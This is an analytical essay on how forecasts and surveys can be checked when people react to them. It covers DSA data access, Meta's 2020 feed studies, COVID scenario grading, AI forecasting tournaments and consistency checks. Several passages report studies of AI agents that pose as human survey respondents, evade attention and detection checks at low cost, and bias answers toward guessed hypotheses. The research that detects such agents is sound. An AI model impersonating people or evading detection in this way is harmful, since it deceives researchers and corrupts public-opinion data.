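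A larger sample doesn't correct the error caused by machine-written responses. With 1,000 responses, the margin of error is about three points, so a two-point error would be hard to notice. With 10,000, the margin is about one point, and analysts would be confident in the wrong figure. If the machine-written share rose from zero to 10 per cent over two years, the survey would show opinion moving two points towards the machine's answers although nobody had changed their mind, and a researcher could easily mistake this shift for persuasion.

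*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tests how well an AI system can pass as a survey respondent. Sean Westwood, the political scientist who also led the research on election forecasts and turnout, gave the program a new personal profile for each trial, including age, education, income, state and party. The program was built on OpenAI's o4-mini model. It kept its earlier answers in memory and could imitate human typing, with occasional mistakes.

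The program made 10 errors in 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch inattentive respondents. Another kind of test uses tasks that are easy for an AI system but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The program declined 97.7 per cent of these tasks. A completed survey cost about five cents, while a typical survey might pay $1.50.

Westwood then examined seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents who favoured one candidate would have been enough to change who was ahead.

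The program could distort results even without instructions to favour anyone. In one experiment, respondents say whether they would support a US military strike on a country that is or isn't a democracy. The program guessed the researchers' hypothesis in over 84 per cent of trials. Its answers supported a strike on a non-democracy 57 per cent of the time and on a democracy 23 per cent, a gap of 34 points. In an earlier study with people, the figures were 50 and 41 per cent, a gap of nine points. If a tenth of the responses in such an experiment came from the program, researchers would measure a gap of 11.5 points and overstate the human effect by more than a quarter.

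Westwood's work shows that machine-written answers can look plausible, but not that they are common. He generated most of the answers directly from the model to save time, without the software that imitates typing and mouse movements. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he didn't test whether a program could remain undetected in a managed panel, where companies check identities, devices and behaviour over many surveys. They distinguish such a program from one that completes a single survey when somebody gives it a link, and from a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer.

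The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected this reply. One of its authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise the company. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, but he writes in his manuscript that he published his analysis code and withheld only the scripts for submitting answers, to prevent misuse.

Prolific also funded a study of how common AI-generated survey responses are. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16 per cent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In a test, the tool had correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and all 124 completed by people. Westwood pointed to Prolific's financial interest and said outsiders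 couldn't verify the results without access to the tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so it may underestimate the problem among other panel members.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide a more open test in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI systems, then kept the five that caught AI systems but that few people failed. These included checks for unnatural typing and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would normally read. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five.

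| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The online failure rates can't be interpreted without the in-person result, where the tests wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of people. If the tests wrongly flag the same share of people online and catch every AI system, the machine-written share p satisfies p + 0.024(1 − p) = failure rate, which gives about 3.7 per cent for Prolific and 39.5 per cent for Mechanical Turk. The real shares could be lower, because some people online may have failed by pasting text or looking up answers, or higher, if some AI systems passed. One specialist who knew all the tests built an AI system that always passed,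 but it cost $6.23 per survey, far more than the $1 payment.

Zhang and colleagues also found that responses they suspected were machine-written made Mechanical Turk respondents seem more accepting of using AI to complete surveys. When asked how ethical the practice is, respondents gave an average rating of 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. Removing the suspect responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

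Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing respondents themselves. Westwood expects surveys based on random addresses to be largely immune, because a fraudster can't arrange to receive the invitation. An open link is much riskier. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot-health survey that received 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

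Random selection doesn't stop a genuine respondent from consulting a chatbot, though. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but others may have been asking a chatbot what to write. Interviewing people in person can largely prevent this, but it costs much more. Even then, people may repeat opinions they formed in earlier conversations with a chatbot, and many people invited may refuse to take part.

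### Donated data and outside audits

Surveys record what people say, but researchers may also need to know what a system showed those people. Europeans can request the data that companies hold about them and donate it to researchers, and volunteers can install software that records what appears on their screens, as Powermeter did. Volunteers may differ from other users, but researchers can ask them questions and compare their answers with what they saw.

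Stravato Emes (2026) explains in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* that donated company records are only partly independent because the company still decides what to store and export. TikTok's files, for example, link to the videos a person watched but don't include them, so researchers lose the content if a link stops working. Studies found that the data companies supply directly to researchers also omitted about half the content that Instagram showed users on its Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed.

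Outside auditors can ask for internal documents that users never see. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly outside audit of each platform or search engine designated "very large", meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026. According to *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Dayanc, 2026), this gave OpenAI until the end of December to comply. According to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU.

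These audits examine whether a company meets its legal duties, such as reducing risks to children and elections. A company could pass one even if its forecasts about users were poor. Auditors also depend on the company's records. Stravato Emes notes that TikTok's auditors couldn't verify whether the company had changed its systems during the period they were examining.

### Access to company data under European law

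Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives independent researchers two ways to obtain data from designated services. Since 2023, they have been able to ask a company directly for data already public on its site. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that a separate procedure for non-public data came fully into effect in October 2025. Both are for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, so a researcher who wants to check a system's forecasts must show how the work relates to such a risk. The rules do not cover banks, hospitals or schools.

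To get non-public data, researchers apply to a national regulator. Most of the companies are based in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes many of the decisions. It assesses the researchers and their project, then sends the company a formal request for the data. The company can ask for changes, and the two sides may go through mediation before access begins. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, which the law firm Matheson wrote after the regulator published guidance in February 2026, says that the regulator had not yet sent any company a formal request.

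Even public data has been hard to get. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7 per cent of researchers' requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International quota-free access to its public data until 30 June for a study of the Hungarian elections. The ruling confirmed that researchers can sue for access in their own country.

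In July the Commission accepted X's promises to provide free access, speed up applications and let eligible researchers collect public data automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that the promises will last and notes that the Commission disclosed few details. A project that tracks applications had not recorded any researcher getting direct access from X.

To check a forecasting system, researchers would need the predictions the company made at the time, the outcomes, and a dated list of changes to the algorithm. The procedure for non-public data could in principle provide all three. But as Stravato Emes argues, even complete platform data can show only what the system did. A log may show that a teenager watched a series of videos about body image, but researchers still need to ask her how the videos made her feel.

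### The dispute over Meta's 2020 election studies

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration between academics and Facebook's owner, Meta, shows why a list of algorithm changes matters. During the 2020 American election, the researchers randomly gave some consenting Facebook users a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed.

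Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the algorithmic feed had changed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In that time, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. The 2023 paper did not report these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that such sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

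By a rough calculation, the ordinary algorithm might have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22 per cent instead of 41. If the share of untrustworthy content is 100 units in the newest-first feed, it is 59.1 in the algorithmic feed. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's figure by 24 per cent, it would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78, without them.

That estimate probably exaggerates the effect of the changes on the experiment, because the changes affected only part of it. Bagchi and colleagues also used a different definition of untrustworthy content, and acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their figure. The emergency changes may not have caused the fall in their data.

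Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might produce different results. Meta responded to the criticism by saying it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study, according to a report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Both Meta and its academic partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions.

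Neither point answers the main objection, which concerns what the experiment measured. Random assignment allowed a fair comparison between the newest-first feed and the algorithm Facebook was using during those weeks, but not the algorithm it used in an ordinary month. Academics who control the analysis can still depend on the company to keep the comparison stable.

Researchers can avoid some of this dependence by working through users' browsers. Science Media Centre Spain describes a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, in which 1,256 volunteers installed an extension that changed how much hostile political content they saw. More exposure increased polarisation and less exposure reduced it, whereas the Meta studies had found no such relationship on Facebook or Instagram. The experiments covered different platforms, years and changes to the feed, so both results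 may be right. X didn't control the extension, although it could have changed its own algorithm during the ten days.

### Companies that classify their own users' conversations

AI companies increasingly use their own models to describe their users. In September 2025, OpenAI staff and academic economists released *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper based on more than a million conversations. OpenAI's models sorted the messages into categories, such as work or private use. They classed about half the messages as "asking", meaning the user wanted information or advice. To protect privacy, the researchers didn't read the messages.

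The researchers compared the model's labels with human labels on a small sample from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Agreement was good on whether a message was about work but poor on whether the user seemed satisfied, a question on which the human labellers also disagreed with one another. The results about work are therefore more reliable than those about satisfaction.

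This check tested the instrument on WildChat users' conversations. ChatGPT's users may write differently, particularly after months of reading ChatGPT's replies. Outsiders still couldn't inspect the messages behind the published figures, and the company that made the chatbot had collected and classified those messages.

Such a change could create a false trend. Suppose users are satisfied in 30 per cent of conversations, and a model correctly labels 80 per cent of these but wrongly labels 10 per cent of the others as satisfied. Its estimate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 31 per cent, which is almost right. A year later, users have picked up the chatbot's way of expressing approval, and the model correctly labels 95 per cent of satisfied conversations. The estimate is now 0.95 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 35.5 per cent, although users are no more satisfied than before.

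A company could detect this by asking a random sample of users each year to let outsiders read a few of their conversations. The outsiders would label the conversations without seeing the model's labels, and could ask the users whether they had been satisfied. Some users would refuse, and their conversations might differ from the rest, so the company should also publish how many agreed.

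## How forecasts are graded where people react to them

Central banks and health agencies were making forecasts about people who react to those forecasts long before AI systems were. They usually state the conditions under which a forecast should hold, so anyone who later compares the forecast with the outcome can also check whether those conditions held.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to compare economic policies. Economists had estimated these models from people's behaviour under past policies. But people's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships these models were built on.

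Suppose unemployment is 6 per cent when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. People have long expected inflation of 2 per cent, and whenever inflation happened to reach 4 per cent, unemployment fell to 5 per cent. A government with these records might conclude that it can keep unemployment at 5 per cent by keeping inflation at 4 per cent. But once people expect 4 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 6 per cent. The records were accurate for the old policy, and more records of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake.

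A central bank's interest rate affects the inflation it forecasts, so the bank states the path of interest rates on which each forecast depends. The Bank of England has long used the path that financial markets expect, while Norway's central bank publishes a forecast of its own rate decisions.

Suppose a central bank forecasts inflation of 2 per cent in two years if its interest rate stays at 4 per cent. It then raises the rate to 5 per cent, and inflation turns out to be 2 per cent. If the bank's model implies that the higher rate should have lowered inflation by half a point, its forecast for the actual policy was 1.5 per cent, which was too low, even though the original forecast matched the outcome. This correction relies on the model's own estimate of what a rate rise does, the kind of estimate Lucas questioned.

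If the interest rate follows the stated path, comparing the forecast with the outcome is a fair test of the model under that policy, though not under any other. If the rate departs from the path, a match may only show that the bank corrected its mistakes. For example, a bank that aims for 2 per cent inflation and forecasts 2 per cent may get 2 per cent because it steered the economy there, not because it predicted well.

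Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a policy does. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of a forecast that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. Voters may choose the Democrats because the economy is already bad, so the forecast could be right even if the party's policies do no harm. Similarly, central banks often raise interest rates because they expect inflation. A forecast of high inflation after a rate rise could be right even though the rise lowers inflation.

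### How the COVID-19 scenarios compared with reality

Epidemiologists distinguish a forecast of what will happen from a scenario projection, which estimates what would happen if stated assumptions about policy or behaviour held. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, written by academics and health officials, describes this distinction as necessary for making the best use of models in an outbreak. In April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts for the next one to four weeks. Behaviour and new variants are much harder to predict over longer periods, so a separate Scenario Modeling Hub began work that December on projections for the following months.

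*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) graded the 14 rounds of projections that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another, such as high or low vaccination with a more or less transmissible variant.

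A projection can miss because its assumptions were wrong or because the model itself was flawed, so Howerton and colleagues checked the assumptions separately. If a round of projections assumed that either 70 or 80 per cent of people would be vaccinated, they checked whether the real figure fell between the two. Reality fell within the assumed range for 14 of the 19 factors they could check, although where the assumptions covered every week, this only means it was within range for most of the period. But new variants that the scenarios had not included made the assumptions wrong in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began.

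To grade the models, Howerton and colleagues dropped the weeks after such a variant had become dominant, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they picked the scenario whose assumptions were closest to what had happened. This left 292 weeks to grade. For 173 of those weeks, they kept two scenarios because they had no data to choose between the two.

Each projection included a 95 per cent interval, a range that should contain the real number 95 per cent of the time if the scenario holds. The individual models' intervals were far too narrow. The hub's combined projection did better because it preserved the disagreement between models. If one model projects 1,000 to 2,000 admissions and another projects 3,000 to 4,000, averaging the ends of the ranges gives 2,000 to 3,000, which is unlikely under both models. Averaging the probabilities, as the hub did after leaving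 out the extremes, gives a range closer to 1,000 to 4,000.

A forecaster could get perfect coverage by always giving enormous ranges, so Howerton and colleagues also used a score that penalises width. For a single 95 per cent interval, the score is

width + 40 × distance by which the outcome falls outside.

Lower scores are better. If the interval is 1,000 to 2,000 and the outcome is 2,100, the score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, or 1,000 + 40 × 100 = 5,000. An interval of 800 to 2,300 would have scored 1,500, and one of 0 to 10,000 would have scored 10,000. The full score, called the weighted interval score, combines the scores for intervals of several widths.

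The table compares the combined projection with a "no change" model, which assumes that numbers stay at their current level, and with the Forecast Hub's forecasts, made four weeks before each date.

| Outcome | Share inside the 95% interval, combined projection | Same share, typical single model | Score compared with "no change" | Score compared with four-week forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% | 46% better | 48% worse |
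| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% | 39% better | 41% worse |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% | 58% better | 104% worse |

"Near target" is too generous a description of the coverage in the paper's abstract, because about one outcome in five fell outside the intervals when only one in twenty should have.

The four-week forecasters had the advantage of newer data. When they forecast the twentieth week of a round, they had seen the first 16 weeks, while the scenario modellers had seen none. But Howerton and colleagues chose the best-matching scenario after the event, which favoured the scenario modellers. Beating a forecast of "no change" is a more modest achievement, but still a real one for projections made months ahead.

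The combined projection was less useful for warning of new waves. It correctly classified 43 per cent of weeks as rising, flat or falling, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. But it identified only 24 per cent of the increases, which are when hospitals most need to prepare.

If the models were sound, the projections for the scenarios closest to reality should have scored best. They did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues conclude that the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might assume too much vaccination and overestimate how fast the virus spreads, so that the two errors cancel.

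The hub missed the timing and size of the wave caused by the Delta variant in 2021, even though its assumptions about how easily Delta spread were reasonable. Howerton and colleagues list several likely causes, including changes in behaviour after cases fell in early summer. The hub's projections were much better for the first Omicron wave, when behaviour was relatively stable.

The hub also influenced the epidemic it was projecting. For example, its work informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide age range from September 2022. Matching scenarios to what happened accounts for some of this influence. If a projection leads more people to get vaccinated, an evaluator can grade the scenario with higher vaccination. But if people read a projection and stay at home, and no scenario includes that response, the projection looks too pessimistic. Howerton and colleagues found no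 data good enough to check the hub's early assumptions about distancing and similar measures.

### What remains untested

Suppose the scenarios assume that 70 or 80 per cent of people are vaccinated, but only 60 per cent are, and hospital admissions exceed every projection. Low vaccination may explain the whole excess, or the models may also be wrong. Howerton and colleagues suggest running the models again with the real figures. This would be a fair test only if the modellers had saved their original code and changed nothing else, because they now know how many people were admitted. Rerunning the models would not help with assumptions about things nobody measured, such as how closely people followed distancing rules.

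Even when one scenario comes true, the others remain untested. Suppose modellers project 10,000 hospital admissions if schools stay open and 6,000 if they close. The schools close and there are 6,000 admissions. This supports the second number but not the claim that closing schools prevented 4,000 admissions. If keeping schools open would have led to 6,500 admissions, closing them prevented only 500.

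Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between scenarios matters most to a government deciding on a measure, and that their evaluation did not test it. A government could estimate this difference by closing schools earlier in some randomly chosen regions, if infections did not spread between regions too quickly.

### Whether a forecast's effects should count as success

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected that British demand for intensive care would far exceed the number of beds unless the government imposed much stricter measures. The government changed its strategy immediately and followed almost all of the team's recommendations within days. Critics later pointed out that far fewer people had died than in the pessimistic projections.

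In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) reply that those projections were conditional on the government not taking stricter measures, so deaths under a different policy don't refute them. They also argue that accuracy shouldn't be the only standard, because a model can succeed by changing the course of an epidemic. They compare such a model to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking, drinking and taking little exercise. If the patient changes his habits and survives, nobody concludes that the doctor was incompetent.

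Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly want hospitals to evaluate medical models by both their accuracy and their effect on treatment and patients. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues more generally that a system's influence creates new responsibilities for those who build, deploy and regulate it.

Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard take the opposite view, writing that influence "is never a legitimate purpose for a model" (quoted in van Basshuysen 2023, *Austinian model evaluation*). They think models should help the public weigh the costs and benefits of each policy. A scientist who builds a model to produce a particular outcome has already chosen for everyone else.

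Van Basshuysen answers that influence and honesty are compatible. A modeller may publish a true estimate of the risk of infection in the hope that more people get vaccinated, and readers can still weigh the risk, which they can't do if the modeller exaggerates it. *Performative Paternalism* notes that van Basshuysen and colleagues also worry about scientists who deliberately use models to steer people. Van Basshuysen and colleagues write that "there should be no wishful modelling", and would let evaluators consider a model's effects afterwards but not let modellers aim for them when building or choosing a model.

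It may be hard to avoid rewarding forecasters for their influence. If a health ministry renews the contracts of the modellers whose warnings changed behaviour most, modellers have a reason to exaggerate even if nobody asks them to. A ministry that wants honest projections should therefore avoid both scoring rules and contract decisions that reward influence.

A forecast's accuracy is also poor evidence that it had a useful effect. In van Basshuysen's example, modellers advise a government to pay people to get vaccinated and correctly predict how many will do so. But the payments achieve nothing, because the same number would have got vaccinated anyway to protect their families.

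### When a forecaster claims that people heeded the warning

Grading forecasts by their effects gives forecasters an excuse for almost any miss. Someone who predicts 10,000 deaths when 3,000 occur can claim that the warning saved 7,000 lives. The forecast and the outcome alone can't show whether that is true, as in cases C and D of the university example. Someone who predicts too few deaths can say that the reassuring number made people careless.

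Forecasters can guard against this by stating in advance what response they expect and how large it will be. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends giving separate forecasts for different responses, so that one number doesn't have to serve as both a warning and an expectation. A health agency might forecast 12,000 hospital admissions if people keep meeting as often as they do now, and 7,000 if they reduce their contacts by 30 per cent.

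Suppose there are then 7,000 admissions. If surveys show that contacts fell by 30 per cent, the agency's explanation is plausible. If contacts fell by only 3 per cent, the expected number was about 11,500, assuming that admissions fall in proportion to contacts. The agency was then wrong by about 4,500 and can't attribute this error to people heeding its warning. The surveys should be independent of the agency, because a large fall in contacts would excuse its error.

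People may also have responded to something other than the forecast. Van Basshuysen and colleagues note that people in many places reduced their contacts before governments told them to, and that it's hard to know whether they were reacting to projections or to other information, such as the current number of infections. Van Basshuysen writes in *Performative Power in Science* that a forecast's influence depends on how many people it reaches, whether they believe it and whether it matters to them. A forecaster who claims to have changed behaviour should therefore be able to show that people saw the forecast, believed it and acted afterwards. Comparing them with people who didn't see it would be better still.

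A forecaster who claims credit for forecasts that failed because people heeded the warning should also give up credit for forecasts that came true partly because people reacted to them. Otherwise, influencing people improves the forecaster's record in both cases.

### What AI forecasting records show

AI systems now have forecasting records that people can check. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, but Metaculus projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, which doesn't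 prove that the two are equally good.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, estimates that building it took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. His system beat entries from four companies that had raised over $15 million between them.

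The cup's human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and its questions covered only four months. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls recent tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". But these tournaments and ForecastBench together make it hard to argue that AI systems are clearly worse than skilled people at ordinary short-term questions.

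Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind that matter most for policy. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best human forecasters, and were preparing a new test. Both AI systems and the best human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, despite doing well in other fields.

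One entry in a forecasting tournament is unlikely to change the price of oil, so the score measures only how well the system predicts events it doesn't affect. A system with a perfect tournament record could still make inaccurate traffic forecasts once a navigation company showed them to every driver. The forecasts would then also have to account for how drivers respond to them, which the tournament never tested.

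Practice on past questions has the same limitation. Developers can have a system forecast a past event using only information available beforehand, compare the forecast with what happened, adjust the system and repeat the process. But nobody saw these forecasts before the events, so even practice on many past elections can't show how voters would react to the system's predictions.

This gap will matter more as people start to use the forecasts. Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the UK government, and some customers use its system to make trading decisions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic's cofounder thinks AI forecasting probably already has a small effect on financial markets.

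Trading profits don't solve the problem. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. This was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is poor evidence of what a typical AI trader earns. An AI system can also profit without being right about the event. If other traders copy its bets, the price moves in its favour and it can sell before anyone knows the outcome. Profits on bets held until the outcome is known are better evidence, but they show only that the system beat the market price on events it may not have influenced.

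A more relevant test would ask a system for two forecasts, one for what happens if nobody sees its answer and one for what happens if everyone does. A coin toss would then decide whether to publish. Evaluators could grade both kinds of forecast by repeating the test across many similar towns or roads. Researchers could also use simulated worlds. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. They could show players a forecast in some runs and hide it in others, although players may not react as voters or patients would.

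### Checking forecasts against one another

Evaluators can find some errors without waiting for the outcome. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for sets of answers that can't all be right. For example, GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would move back and forth over time, although a record can only improve. Fluri and colleagues proposed such checks for systems that may be better than any human judge and for questions without a known answer.

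*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies the idea to probabilities. The table describes four of its checks, with invented forecasts that would fail them.

| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 60% that workers will strike, 50% that they won't |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words must get the same answer | 60% that workers will strike, 45% that a strike will take place |
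| Consequence | An event can't be more likely than something it implies | 30% that over 1,000 workers will strike, 20% that over 500 will |
| And-or | Two events must add up to the same total as "both" and "at least one" | 50% for a strike at factory A, 40% at factory B, 10% at both, 70% at one or more |

Someone who bet on the forecasts in the first row would lose money whatever happened. At those odds, a ticket that pays $1 if workers strike costs 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if they don't costs 50 cents. Together, the two tickets cost $1.10 and always pay $1.

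Similar checks can test conditional forecasts before the outcome is known. Suppose that during an epidemic a system gives a 30 per cent chance that schools will close, a 10 per cent chance that hospitals will run out of beds if schools close, and a 60 per cent chance that they will run out if schools stay open. The overall chance of running out must be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 60 = 45 per cent. If the system answers 20 per cent when asked directly, at least one of its four answers is wrong.

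But a forecaster can be consistent and still wrong. In case B of the university example, the forecast that 40 per cent would leave was too high and came true only because its use drove more students out. Suppose the model had also predicted that 25 per cent would leave in the first term, 15 per cent later and 60 per cent not at all. These forecasts add up to 100 per cent and agree with the overall one, so the model would pass the consistency check as well as the accuracy check.

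Influence can also make each of two inconsistent forecasts correct. In the bank example, a published forecast of a 10 per cent chance of a run would be right, and so would one of 90 per cent. A system might answer 90 per cent when asked whether there will be a run, and 90 per cent again when asked on another occasion whether the bank will escape one. These answers add up to 180 per cent instead of 100, so they fail the negation check, but either would be correct if it were the only one published.

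Testers can avoid this confusion by adding the same condition to every question. If the condition is that nobody will read the answer, they are checking only private predictions. To check public ones, they have to state in each question exactly which forecast people will have seen.
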